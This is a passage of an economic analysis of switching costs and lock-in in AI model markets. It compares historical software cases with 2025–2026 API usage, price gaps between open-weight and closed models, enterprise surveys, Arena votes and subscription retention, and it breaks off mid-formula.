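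This evidence has a selection problem. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote during the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which they opposed, and they looked for markets where Microsoft had clearly succeeded or failed. Such markets are likely to include dramatic changes of leader. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) covered a broader set of 19 markets in hardware, software and services, and found that better entrants usually became dominant within three to five years. Ratchford (2009) called their evidence for software compelling, though the commentary is titled *Quality May Not Win*. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) found that both quality and network effects mattered in American video games from 1995 to 2007, and that their influence changed over the life of a product generation. None of these studies rules out strong lock-in elsewhere, because a company that considers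 an incumbent unbeatable may never launch its better product, leaving no entrant to study.

### Whether federal agencies stayed with their supplier

The US government's purchases of mainframes, the large shared computers of the time, are less open to this problem because the records cover ordinary purchases as well as famous ones. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement* (Greenstein, 1990 working paper; journal article 1993) reconstructed purchases by comparing each year's federal inventory with the next. The main sample has 559 purchases from the five largest suppliers between 1972 and 1983, all by offices that had systems from one supplier or none.

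Past use was generally a good predictor of which vendor an office chose, but IBM was an exception. Offices with only IBM systems chose IBM again 56% of the time, compared with 84% for Honeywell and 73% for Univac. In private companies, about 90% of IBM's customers stayed. Many people in the field blamed politics, because Jack Brooks, an influential congressman, was known for scrutinising purchases from IBM.

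Greenstein tested another explanation. Many offices still had machines from IBM's 1400 series, which dated from the early 1960s. Software for those machines did not run properly on IBM's later 360 and 370 models, so an office that replaced its 1400 had to rewrite its programs whichever supplier it chose. Owners of a 360 or 370 could move to a newer IBM system and keep their software.

The statistical model was a logit, like the equation for choosing an AI model in the previous section, so its results estimate what past use was worth. The last column below converts these estimates into the chance that the incumbent wins against four otherwise equal suppliers, leaving out smaller terms such as those for the age and amount of equipment.

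| What the office already had | Value of past use | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 20% |
| A system from a supplier other than IBM | 2.84 | 81% |
| An IBM 360 or 370 | 1.89 | 62% |
| Only older IBM systems | −0.47 | 14% |

The estimate in the last row is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so having sold an office an old, incompatible computer gave IBM no detectable advantage. Comparing the two IBM rows gives better evidence of switching costs than a loyalty rate does, because the supplier is the same in both and the difference is whether the old software still works.

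This evidence isn't conclusive. Offices that bought a 360 may have had needs that IBM was especially good at meeting, and Greenstein acknowledges that satisfaction with a supplier can look like a switching cost. The amount of equipment an office owned made little difference, which suggests that switching costs were mostly one-off, such as training staff and setting up an operating system. The sample also leaves out offices with several suppliers, where switching was probably easiest. But if the switching-cost interpretation is right, a supplier can destroy its own advantage by releasing a product that doesn't work with what customers built for the last one. An AI developer runs the same risk if the instructions customers wrote for one version of its model stop working on the next.

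### How programmers choose a language

Programming languages resemble AI models in that a programmer can choose again with every project. *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) draws on surveys and on more than 200,000 projects from 2000 to 2010 on SourceForge, a site for sharing open-source software.

One survey asked 1,679 people, most of them professional programmers, how important 14 factors were in choosing the language for their latest project. The availability of open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, ranked first, and over 60% gave it medium or strong importance. The next four were existing code that the project extended, use of the language elsewhere in the group, personal experience and the team's experience. The language's simplicity ranked last, with only about 25% giving it medium or strong importance. Its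 safety and particular features also ranked low. Existing code and experience mattered more in large companies than in small ones.

Libraries are the clearest example here of an indirect network effect. Existing code and experience are mainly switching costs, but they don't always keep people from taking up a new language, since 21% of respondents had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it.

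The project records show what developers did rather than what they said mattered to them. Averaged equally across languages, developers used the same language for their next project 18% of the time and moved to one of the six most popular languages 52% of the time. The 18% figure understates how often developers stayed with a language, because it gives an obscure language as much weight as Java, which appeared in a fifth of all projects. Moves to a technically similar language were fairly rare. Meyerovich and Rabkin found that a simple model using only a language's popularity and the developer's past use predicted more than 75% of choices.

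This strongly supports predicting spread from past behaviour. But the researchers did not run a competing model based on language quality, and there is no agreed quality ranking for such a model to use. Some languages may also be popular because they are good. Selection bias is less of a worry than in the spreadsheet cases because the records include many languages that never became popular, although SourceForge's list left out some of the rarest.

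### From TensorFlow to PyTorch

In the late 2010s, many AI researchers switched frameworks, the large code libraries that handle the mathematics of building and training neural networks. Google's TensorFlow was the leading framework until Facebook's PyTorch caught up. The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019) describes researchers leaving TensorFlow "in droves", with PyTorch's share of papers rising at every top conference.

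Gradient Flow's *One simple graphic* reports that about 1,800 papers on a popular research preprint site mentioned TensorFlow in the first half of 2019, and a similar number mentioned PyTorch. Gradient Flow's *One simple chart* reports that PyTorch's count had grown 194% in a year, and TensorFlow's 23%. These figures imply that PyTorch's share of the combined mentions rose from about 30% to about 50% over that year. Mentions are a crude measure of use, since a paper may name a framework that its authors did not use.

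These figures also show that TensorFlow was still growing when it lost its lead. Some researchers certainly switched, but much of the change could have come from newcomers and new projects choosing PyTorch.

The usual explanation for researchers' move from TensorFlow to PyTorch is that PyTorch made experiments easier. In early versions of TensorFlow, a programmer normally had to describe an entire calculation before running any of it. PyTorch worked out the calculation as the program ran, so a researcher could change a model and see the effect at once. Trencseni (2019), in *Pytorch in 2019*, credits this design for PyTorch's success in research. PyTorch also added support for TensorBoard, TensorFlow's tool for monitoring training, so people who switched could keep using it.

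Companies moved away from TensorFlow more slowly than researchers did. Around the start of 2020 it was still more popular with companies, which Gradient Flow attributed to TensorFlow's better tools for running finished models and the larger number of firms selling support for it. Switching may also have been harder for companies because they had systems to keep running, whereas researchers often start afresh with each paper. But the two groups also wanted different things, so the difference in speed does not prove that switching costs slowed companies down. TensorFlow is also an obvious case to pick because the change was so dramatic. A fair sample would include all the frameworks that tried to overtake it and failed.

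### How long old versions last

People may also stay with an old version of a product after its maker has released a new one. GCN's *Spreadsheet software* (1999), a survey of government computer users in the United States, gives user ratings and installed base for October 1999. Excel 97 held 69% of the installed base, although users rated it fourth. The version before it, Excel 7.0, ranked second but held 10%. The much older Excel 4.0 and 5.0 and the new Excel 2000 together held about 8%.

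The ratings were therefore a poor predictor of which version people had. Most users had moved on from the oldest versions, but hardly anyone had the newest one yet. Excel 7.0's rating may be too high, since people still using it in 1999 may have been especially fond of it. Upgrades also cost money, so some people may have kept an older version to avoid paying.

Mainframes stayed in use longer than individual versions of web browsers. In Greenstein's data, just over 40% of purchases by IBM's existing customers came from offices that still had a machine from the 1400 series, a decade or more after its heyday. Liebowitz and Margolis report that most web browsers in use in the late 1990s were very recent versions. New versions were free, and users had little to lose by updating, since the only personal data to carry over was a list of favourite sites. Free updates are less likely to spread so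 quickly when other software depends on the old version.

### When leaders lost their lead

Leaders lost their position in several of these cases, at very different speeds.

| Leader | Challenger | Speed of the change | Main advantages of the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisiCalc | Lotus 1-2-3 | Overtaken in under a year | Many more functions |
| Lotus 1-2-3 | Excel | Overtaken in about five years | Better reviews, early move to Windows |
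| Managing Your Money | Quicken | Overtaken within three years | Similar quality at about a quarter of the list price |
| Netscape Navigator | Internet Explorer | Forty-point shift in two years | Better reviews, free with Windows |
| TensorFlow, in research | PyTorch | From 30% to 50% of mentions in a year | Easier experiments |

A large advantage in quality helped challengers most. SuperCalc's advantage over 1-2-3 was small and disputed, and SuperCalc won few users from it, whereas Excel and 1-2-3 itself won over most reviewers. Quicken is the exception, because it was much cheaper than its rival and so only had to match it in quality. Its customers were also households paying with their own money. A forecaster should therefore expect price to matter more when the buyer has little to convert and nobody to retrain.

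Compatibility made it easier to switch. The only incompatible spreadsheets in Gandal's data for 1989 to 1991 cost $60 or less, so Excel, at about $500, must have been able to exchange files with 1-2-3. But compatibility alone didn't win the market. Quattro and dozens of cheaper programs were compatible too, and they stayed behind. A poor converter may not help much. IBM offered its 1400-series customers software that let a 360 imitate their old machines, but government auditors advised them to rewrite their programs instead.

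Many of the new leaders also benefited from users who had little to lose by choosing a newer product. Some were newcomers, like the researchers entering machine learning in the late 2010s. *PC World* recommended Excel for training new spreadsheet users while still weighing whether existing users should switch. Others were experienced users whose earlier investment had lost its value, as happened to Lotus's customers with the move from DOS to Windows and to IBM's with the end of the 1400 series. A rival may then win a customer of ten years almost as easily as a new one.

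## What API usage records show about firms and developers

Researchers who study past competition between software products have to use prices, sales and inventories to infer who switched. They have more direct evidence for AI models, because the companies that carry requests to the models log every one. OpenRouter publishes daily token counts for each model it offers. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, keeps a private record of how many tokens each customer firm sends to each model. Demirer and colleagues used OpenRouter counts for 2025 and Azure records from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and another has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models. Outsiders can check the OpenRouter counts but not the Azure records.

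### How quickly the leaders changed in 2025

In early December 2025, the ten most used models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February, so February's usage would have been a poor predictor of the year's leading models. Choosing the models by their December usage somewhat exaggerates the change, because any list of current leaders will have had smaller shares in the past. Still, models available in February handled at most about 40% of tokens in December. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the most used models early in the year, had almost no share left by then.

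Model developers stayed among the leaders longer than individual model versions did. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early in the year, Google had just over 40% by the summer, and xAI led later on, after releasing the cheap coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in August. Google and Anthropic together held more than half of all tokens until September. Someone who predicted that these two would be the main suppliers would have been right for most of the year, but could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

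Capability rankings were also a poor guide to which models people used. Demirer and colleagues matched the tokens to model scores on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, which then ran from 0 to 1. At the end of 2025, the best model scored above 0.7, but the median token came from a model that scored 0.44, and only about a tenth of tokens came from models that scored above 0.6. Most use therefore went to models well below the frontier, even though switching to the best model on this platform took only a small change of settings.

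Capability still mattered, since the median rose from 0.3 in January as better models came out. How much it mattered depended on the task, with an average score of 0.51 for tokens used in programming and 0.32 for those used in translation. Programmers switched to each new Claude model almost immediately, while people using AI for marketing or trivia were slower to adopt Google's latest models.

### Moving within a family and between developers

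When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell at once, by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 later took over from 3.7 in the same way. Price cannot explain these moves, because Anthropic charged almost the same for each version. Much of the traffic moved to the better model within weeks, so switching costs between versions of Sonnet must have been low for many users. They were not low for everyone, since 3.7 kept substantial use after Sonnet 4 arrived.

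Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier paper by one of the same economists, found equally quick adoption of Google's models. Use of a new model jumped on release and settled within a few weeks. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of those declined, so its tokens must have come from new users or new projects. Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate switching to Grok Code Fast 1 either, although it took a large share of the market from Google and Anthropic. A fall in a model's market share can therefore look like customers leaving when they are only taking new work elsewhere.

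Customers were slower to switch between developers. In April 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding test on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, scored 60.4%. Gemini also cost less, at $1.25 per million input tokens against $3 for Sonnet. Programmers on OpenRouter still used Sonnet more. Fradkin considers several explanations, including qualities that the tests miss, the Claude brand and coding tools tuned to work with Claude. Google had also limited how many requests people could send to the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held back its use for a while. Even so, Google as a whole had overtaken Anthropic by the middle of the year.

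### How many models a firm uses

In mid-2023, more than three-quarters of the firms in the Azure records used only one model in a given month. Two years later, slightly more than half did. Most of the firms that used more than one model sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that firms were trying out alternatives rather than dividing work between models.

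The records are a poor test of whether this pattern reflects loyalty. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon could appear to use only one model. A firm halfway through replacing one GPT model with another would appear to use two. The percentages also count firms, not tokens, so a small company has the same weight as a bank. They do show that few firms used a second model on Azure for much of their work, so few had the ease of switching that multi-homing can provide.

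Fradkin found much more use of multiple models among apps that buy through OpenRouter. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code sent more tokens to Claude 3.7 Sonnet than to any other model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second and DeepSeek also had substantial use. An app's total combines the choices of many people, so this pattern is consistent with each person using only one model.

### The early users who stayed

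*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the model they started with and the month they started, then measured how many came back later. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40% of the people who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using that model five months later. People who started later were much less likely to stay. *State of AI* compares this pattern to Cinderella's slipper. When a new model is the first to do a difficult job well, the people who needed that job done build their systems around it and then have little reason to leave.

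All the authors work for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They recommend retention figures like these to investors as a sign of lasting advantage. The counts may still be correct, but this is a reason to examine the explanation closely, especially because it doesn't separate good fit from lock-in.

The evidence favours good fit over switching costs as the reason customers stay with a model. Switching costs depend on what a customer has built, so people who started in August should have been about as reluctant to leave as people who started in May, but they left sooner. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most used models of early 2025, yet every group that started with it also left quickly, so popularity alone did not keep users. Some DeepSeek users left and came back a few months later. Lock-in does little to explain why customers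 who had already left would return, but a low price or a good fit could.

The case for good fit is still incomplete. The researchers saw no prompts or answers, and their main evidence that a model suited its first users is that those users stayed. Early users may have been more committed because they had products to run, while later ones were experimenting. The measure also counts anyone who comes back at all as having stayed, and a customer who moves from Sonnet 4 to the next Sonnet as lost. A better test would follow the May group after a rival had become both cheaper and better at the job they use the model for. If they still stayed, switching costs would be the likely reason.

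### The price gap as a test of lock-in

Customers who can switch freely should not pay much more for one product than for another that is just as good, so a large price gap between similar models may indicate lock-in. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured the gap between closed and open-weight models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and received 96% of spending. Over the summer they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, eight times the $0.23 for open-weight models; over the whole period, the ratio was about six. Yet open-weight models scored about 90% as high on a graduate-level science test, and in early 2025 they typically matched the best closed model within 13 weeks. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

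Studies disagree about how much open-weight models were used that year. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues put the share at consistently below 30% of tokens, but later in the paper they describe a rise from about 25% in January to 45% in August, followed by a fall to 25% in December. OpenRouter's own logs make the higher peak plausible. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models alone reached nearly 30% in some weeks, while those from other countries averaged 13.7% over the year. All open-weight models averaged about 27%, so "below 30%" fits the average and the start and end of the year, but not the summer peak. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures stay between 15% and 30% even in summer, perhaps because the studies treated free use differently.

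Many customers paid more for models that scored lower on tests. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on a science test and 0.52 on a coding test, compared with 0.67 and 0.46 for GPT-4.1. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching from closed models to better and cheaper open-weight ones wherever they existed would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 70%.

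They also estimated the size of the unexplained preference for closed models with the regression

ln(tokens) = β₁·ln(price) + β₂·(test scores) + β₃·(open-weight) + ε,

where each observation is one model in July 2025. The estimate of β₃ ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, depending on which tests they included. An open-weight model therefore had 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with the same price and scores. On the scale of the choice equation introduced earlier, being open-weight counted against a model by 1.0 to 2.1 units. For comparison, Greenstein's estimate of what an office's existing 360 or 370 was worth to IBM was 1.89. The AI figure is less secure, because some versions of the regression gave results too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

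Switching costs are one of ten possible causes that Nagle and Yue list for this penalty. Others include trust in established brands, fear of foreign models, ignorance of the alternatives and weaknesses that the tests do not detect. They could not separate these causes, but other evidence helps to do so.

Habits formed on OpenRouter can't explain much of closed models' share of its traffic. If past use were the main cause, newcomers should have chosen open-weight models much more often than existing customers did. Fradkin found that the platform's traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April, so at least four-fifths of April's traffic was additional to January's. Closed models still took about 80% of tokens that summer. Habits formed elsewhere might explain much of their share, for example if a company arrived with instructions it had already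 tuned for a GPT model.

Inattention probably played a part. Nagle and Yue note that customers could have made some of the same savings by moving to newer closed models, which suggests that some were not keeping track of the market. Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that charged 1% less handled about 1.1% more tokens. That is a weak response for essentially the same product, and some of it came from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, but some customers were probably ignoring small price differences even when they faced no switching costs.

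The remaining explanation is that the closed models were better in ways the tests did not measure. If so, open-weight models should have gained customers quickly once they improved in those ways, even if the price gap stayed the same, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

### What changed in 2026

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats the price gap of 2025 as evidence of switching costs, but reports that the pattern partly reversed. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had 23% of OpenRouter's traffic. The open-weight share rose from 31% to 78% as OpenRouter's weekly total grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens, which implies that closed models lost share even though their own traffic grew from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion tokens a week.

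| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week of 1 December 2025 | Week of 23 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion | 116 times |
| Closed models | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion | 15 times |

Closed models lost two-thirds of their share while their use grew fifteenfold, and by December 2026 they had well under half of OpenRouter's tokens. The totals do not show what individual customers did, so existing users of closed models may have stayed, left or added an open-weight model for new work. The shift is therefore weak evidence against lock-in among existing customers, but strong evidence against the idea that closed models' large share in 2025 would carry over to new use.

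A similar change took place on Vercel's AI Gateway, another service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Open-weight models processed 29% of its tokens in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, and 56% by August, according to Kitson's (2026) *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The average price per token on Vercel fell by 23% in August.

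According to press reports, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, led OpenRouter by tokens in 30 weeks up to late November. Such counts can mislead if they include only the models in the public top ten. In the week to 7 December, Chinese developers had seven of the ten places on OpenRouter's list and 85% of the tokens that went to those ten models, but their share of all traffic was smaller. If the platform was still handling about 250 trillion tokens a week, those seven models alone had half of all tokens, so the Chinese lead at the end of the year does not depend on the method of counting, though earlier and narrower leads might. The investor Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% in mid-2026, but that was a share of the "named" models, not of all traffic.

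Better open-weight models are the most obvious cause of the shift. OpenRouter reports that in January and February only a few developers had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight models became capable of this work later in the year. The news site Dataconomy reports that M2.5, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, scored 80.2% on a software engineering test, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader in September, at 60% of the price. An October revision of the Artificial Analysis index widened that gap to 12 points, so how far open-weight models had caught up depends on the test.

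Agents also made price more important. A person who asks a chatbot a question may not notice a tenfold difference in the price of a token, but a company whose agents send tens of thousands of tokens with each request will. In the first full week of January, agent requests on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.00 per million tokens, compared with $0.82 for requests that looked human. By early November, the agent average had fallen to $0.12, while the human average had fallen only to $0.41. Some of this drop came from caching, in which a seller stores text that a model has already processed and charges much less to use it again, but the gap still suggests that agent traffic went to cheap models much more than human traffic did. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Dataconomy that Chinese open-weight models were especially common in agents run by American companies.

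This fits the weaker version of the capability hypothesis, in which customers choose on price among the models that are good enough for the job. Cheap open-weight models were already available in 2025, but most customers chose others. Open-weight models gained most of the traffic after they became good enough for agents and agents had become the main source of traffic.

The new leaders also lost usage quickly. Tencent's Hy4 Flash entered OpenRouter's list in third place for the thirty days to 7 December, but its token use fell by 65% in the last week of that period. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 fell by 28% in the same week and remained far ahead, while use of Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive model, rose by 46%. Such drops can come from a single large customer or the end of a free offer, but they would be very unusual if most of the traffic were locked in.

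### Tokens and money

Spending shifted toward open-weight models much more slowly than token use did. In November 2026, closed models had nearly three-quarters of the spending on OpenRouter but less than a quarter of the tokens. They cost about ten times as much per token as open-weight models, up from about six times in 2025. On Vercel in June, Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, according to Constellation Research, while open-weight models had almost as many tokens as Anthropic but less than 4% of the spending.

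Even so, the open-weight share of spending on OpenRouter rose from 4% in the summer of 2025 to about a quarter, even as total spending grew rapidly. From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, as the average price of a token fell by 84%. Since early October, spending has not kept up with the growth in tokens. OpenRouter suggests that developers and companies may have started to manage their AI costs more carefully.

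Spending and token counts lead to different forecasts. In December 2025, past spending correctly predicted that closed models would still take most of the money a year later, while past token counts wrongly predicted that they would still handle most of the text. Buyers may keep expensive models for work where mistakes are serious and be slow to change anything there, or the closed models may be better at that work. Spending data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

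### Companies that buy directly

These marketplaces attract customers who want to be able to switch, so their figures understate lock-in elsewhere. OpenRouter also had only about 1% of the market in 2025, according to Nagle and Yue. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the customers most sensitive to price and capability. Among these buyers, old versions lose share within each app that uses them, so existing customers do replace their models. According to the paper, big companies that have tested a model inside their own systems will probably switch more slowly. Makers of consumer products may switch faster, because they usually give everyone the new model on the day of its release.

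The best evidence about big companies comes from surveys by investors. According to Menlo Ventures' annual report on corporate AI, *2026* (2026), open-weight models accounted for 19% of companies' model use in 2026, up from 11% the year before, but only 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

| Open-weight models | Share of use | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | 21% | 4% |
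| Vercel, June 2026 (Constellation Research) | 29% | under 4% |
| Companies, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 19% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 (OpenRouter) | 78% | about 26% |

In 2026, companies overall were therefore about where OpenRouter's customers had been in the summer of 2025. Higher switching costs would produce such a delay, but so would other differences. Companies may give AI harder work, and their security departments may ban Chinese models, which limits access but is not lock-in. The next year or two should help show which explanation is right. If switching costs are only slowing companies down, their use of open-weight models should keep rising even if the models don't get any better.

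In an earlier Menlo survey of companies, from mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had done neither, according to the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. This matches the pattern for Claude Sonnet on OpenRouter, where people readily changed versions but changed model developers less often. heise's *Changing of the guard* reports that performance was the top reason for changing supplier, at 61%, compared with 36% for price.

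OpenAI's share of this market nevertheless fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, and Anthropic took the lead with 32%. The lead could change quickly even though customers rarely switched, because spending on models more than doubled between November 2024 and mid-2025. When a market doubles and all the new business goes to rivals, the leader's share halves even if it keeps every customer. Loyalty among existing customers is therefore a poor reason to expect a leader to stay ahead while most of the spending is new.

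Surveys differ on which AI company leads. Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic's share of companies' API spending rose from 40% to 55% in the year to late 2026, and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) presents a survey of 100 of the world's largest companies for Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI had about 56% of those companies' spending on AI models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, so each investor's survey put one of its own holdings first. The difference may still be real, because Menlo counted API spending across companies in general, while the other survey covered very large companies and was published nine months earlier. Both surveys found that Anthropic was gaining.

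Google's position varies even more by data source. In Menlo's figures, its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. That drop is too large for a market where most spending is locked in, unless nearly all the growth went to Google's rivals. But Google overtook Anthropic in spending on OpenRouter at the end of November, so it was apparently losing ground with companies that buy directly and gaining ground with developers who can change models at any time.

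## What consumers choose in blind votes, surveys and payments

Most people use AI models through a chatbot rather than an API, and most of them pay nothing. Blind votes show which answers people prefer when the company's name is hidden, while card payments show what they buy when they know the company. If people prefer one company's answers in blind votes but buy from another, something other than the answers must explain their choice.

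### What voters like in an answer

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, which had by then changed its name to LMArena. The votes date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, and about 129,000 of them concern conversations in English. Voters could pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both. Caoui's statistical model gives each answer a score:

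U = β·(features of the answer) + γ·(features of the AI model) + ξ + ε.

The answer's features are its length, formatting, tone and ease of reading, and the AI model's features include its test scores from Artificial Analysis. ξ is the rest of the AI model's quality, and ε is chance. The weights β and γ depend on the person and the question. To allow for this, Caoui converts each question into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then reduces them to the three combinations that best predict votes. The weight on a table, for example, can then be high when someone wants information and low when they want a piece of writing.

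Voters generally preferred models that did well on tests. On an index where models scored from 8 to 73, a 10-point lead added 0.34 units to an answer's score, enough to win about 58% of the votes that picked a side against an otherwise identical answer. Presentation also mattered a lot. An extra 1,200 tokens or so (one standard deviation) added 0.69 units, about the same as a 20-point lead on the index. Caoui warns that longer answers also tend to be more complete, so voters were not simply rewarding padding.

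Caoui then estimated how much the average user gained from new models between July 2024 and July 2025. For someone who could choose the best model for every question, the benefit rose from 4.60 to 6.35 units. It would have risen only to 5.66 if the 2025 models had written in the average style of the 2024 models. Capability therefore accounts for about 61% of the gain, and presentation accounts for the rest. Capability's share was 71% in coding and 57% in casual conversation.

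The votes also suggest that one reason people stay with a chatbot is that they like its style. Voters mostly agreed on the value of capability, but their tastes in style varied more. Claude's answers tended to be shorter than its rivals', so someone who likes short answers might use Claude for years without being locked in. Heckman warned that a stable taste like this can look like an effect of past use.

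Arena's voters are not typical chatbot users. About 21% of their English conversations concerned mathematics or coding, compared with about 8% of conversations on ChatGPT. Caoui adjusted for the mix of questions but could not adjust for the kind of people who vote.

### How far to trust the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argues that Arena's rankings favour large developers. These companies received more of the voting data, which they could use to train their models. Some also tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

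Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates that score even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If luck typically moves a score by 5 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 10 points too high on average. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes instead of 50%, so selection alone would have little effect on the ranking unless the top models were nearly tied. Training a model on the voting data could have a much larger effect.

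LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that it did not treat a company unfairly if a rival chose to test more. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem. The criticism matters less for Caoui's analysis, which uses only publicly available models and treats votes as evidence of what people like rather than what a model can do. If a developer tunes a model to please voters and then releases that same model, the votes still measure how much voters like it.

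### How long subscribers keep paying

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on paying customers, using American credit and debit card records for 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for a product from at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic.

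Other sources also show that few consumers pay for AI. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that about 2% of households paid, according to PNC Bank. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 4.5% of consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

Most new subscribers stop paying within a year. The table combines figures from the same card records, reported in Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026) and 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026).

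| New subscribers still paying | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

Of the four companies, Google kept the smallest share of its subscribers. Kitson puts its one-year retention at just over 20%, while 凤凰网 puts it at 25%. The lower figure fits better with Egan and colleagues' range of 20% to 45% for all four. By comparison, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their subscribers for a year, according to Faisal's *Harvard Study* (2026). AI apps more broadly also lose subscribers about 30% faster than other subscription apps, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Apps Earn 41% More Per Payer but Churn 30% Faster* (2026).

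The longer subscribers stay, the less likely they are to leave. OpenAI lost 23% of its new subscribers in the first month, but only about 3% a month in the second half of the year, judging from the table. Paying for ChatGPT may create a habit, or the people who like it least may leave first, and the retention curve would look the same either way.

Some subscribers may also have forgotten to cancel. When a bank replaces a customer's card, a subscription may stop unless the customer enters the new details. Retention at other subscription services drops sharply in months when cards are replaced, which suggests that many people had been paying for something they would not actively have chosen. If inattention is the cause, the size of the drop implies that the average subscriber reconsiders the subscription in only about 18% of months, ranging from 4% to 50% across services. A switching cost could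 produce the same drop, because it discourages people from cancelling in ordinary months and from renewing when they get a new card.

In their first month, 23% of new ChatGPT subscribers cancelled, so more than 18% must have reconsidered their subscriptions. Inattention more plausibly explains the low cancellation rate later in the year. If 18% of subscribers reconsider each month and 3% cancel, five out of six of those who reconsider decide to stay.

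### Why subscriptions can look both short and sticky

PNC's findings sound very different. According to CBS News, the bank found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average. It concluded that many users were getting lasting value from them.

The two sets of findings are compatible. If subscribers leave at a steady rate between the points in the table, a new OpenAI subscriber makes an average of about 7.4 monthly payments in the first year. An average of seven months is therefore consistent with more than half of subscribers leaving within a year. PNC also described a change over time, and retention can improve from year to year while staying well below Netflix's.

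Retention rates also depend on which subscribers are counted. The data company YipitData tracked people who were already paying for ChatGPT, but not Claude, at the end of 2025, and found that 80% were still paying six months later. The table gives 55% for new subscribers over the same length of time. Many existing subscribers joined long ago and have shown that they want the product, while new subscribers include everyone who is just trying it. Applying the 80% figure to new customers would greatly overestimate how many stay.

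### Loyalty to AI and loyalty to a company

Egan and colleagues also wanted to know why some people pay for two services. Someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general, or because having one makes the other more useful. The first reason leaves the companies competing for the same customer, while the second means that they help each other. The researchers separated the two with a method that the economist Matthew Gentzkow developed in 2007. In simplified form, a person's benefit from paying for services A and B together is

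u_A + u_B + Γ,

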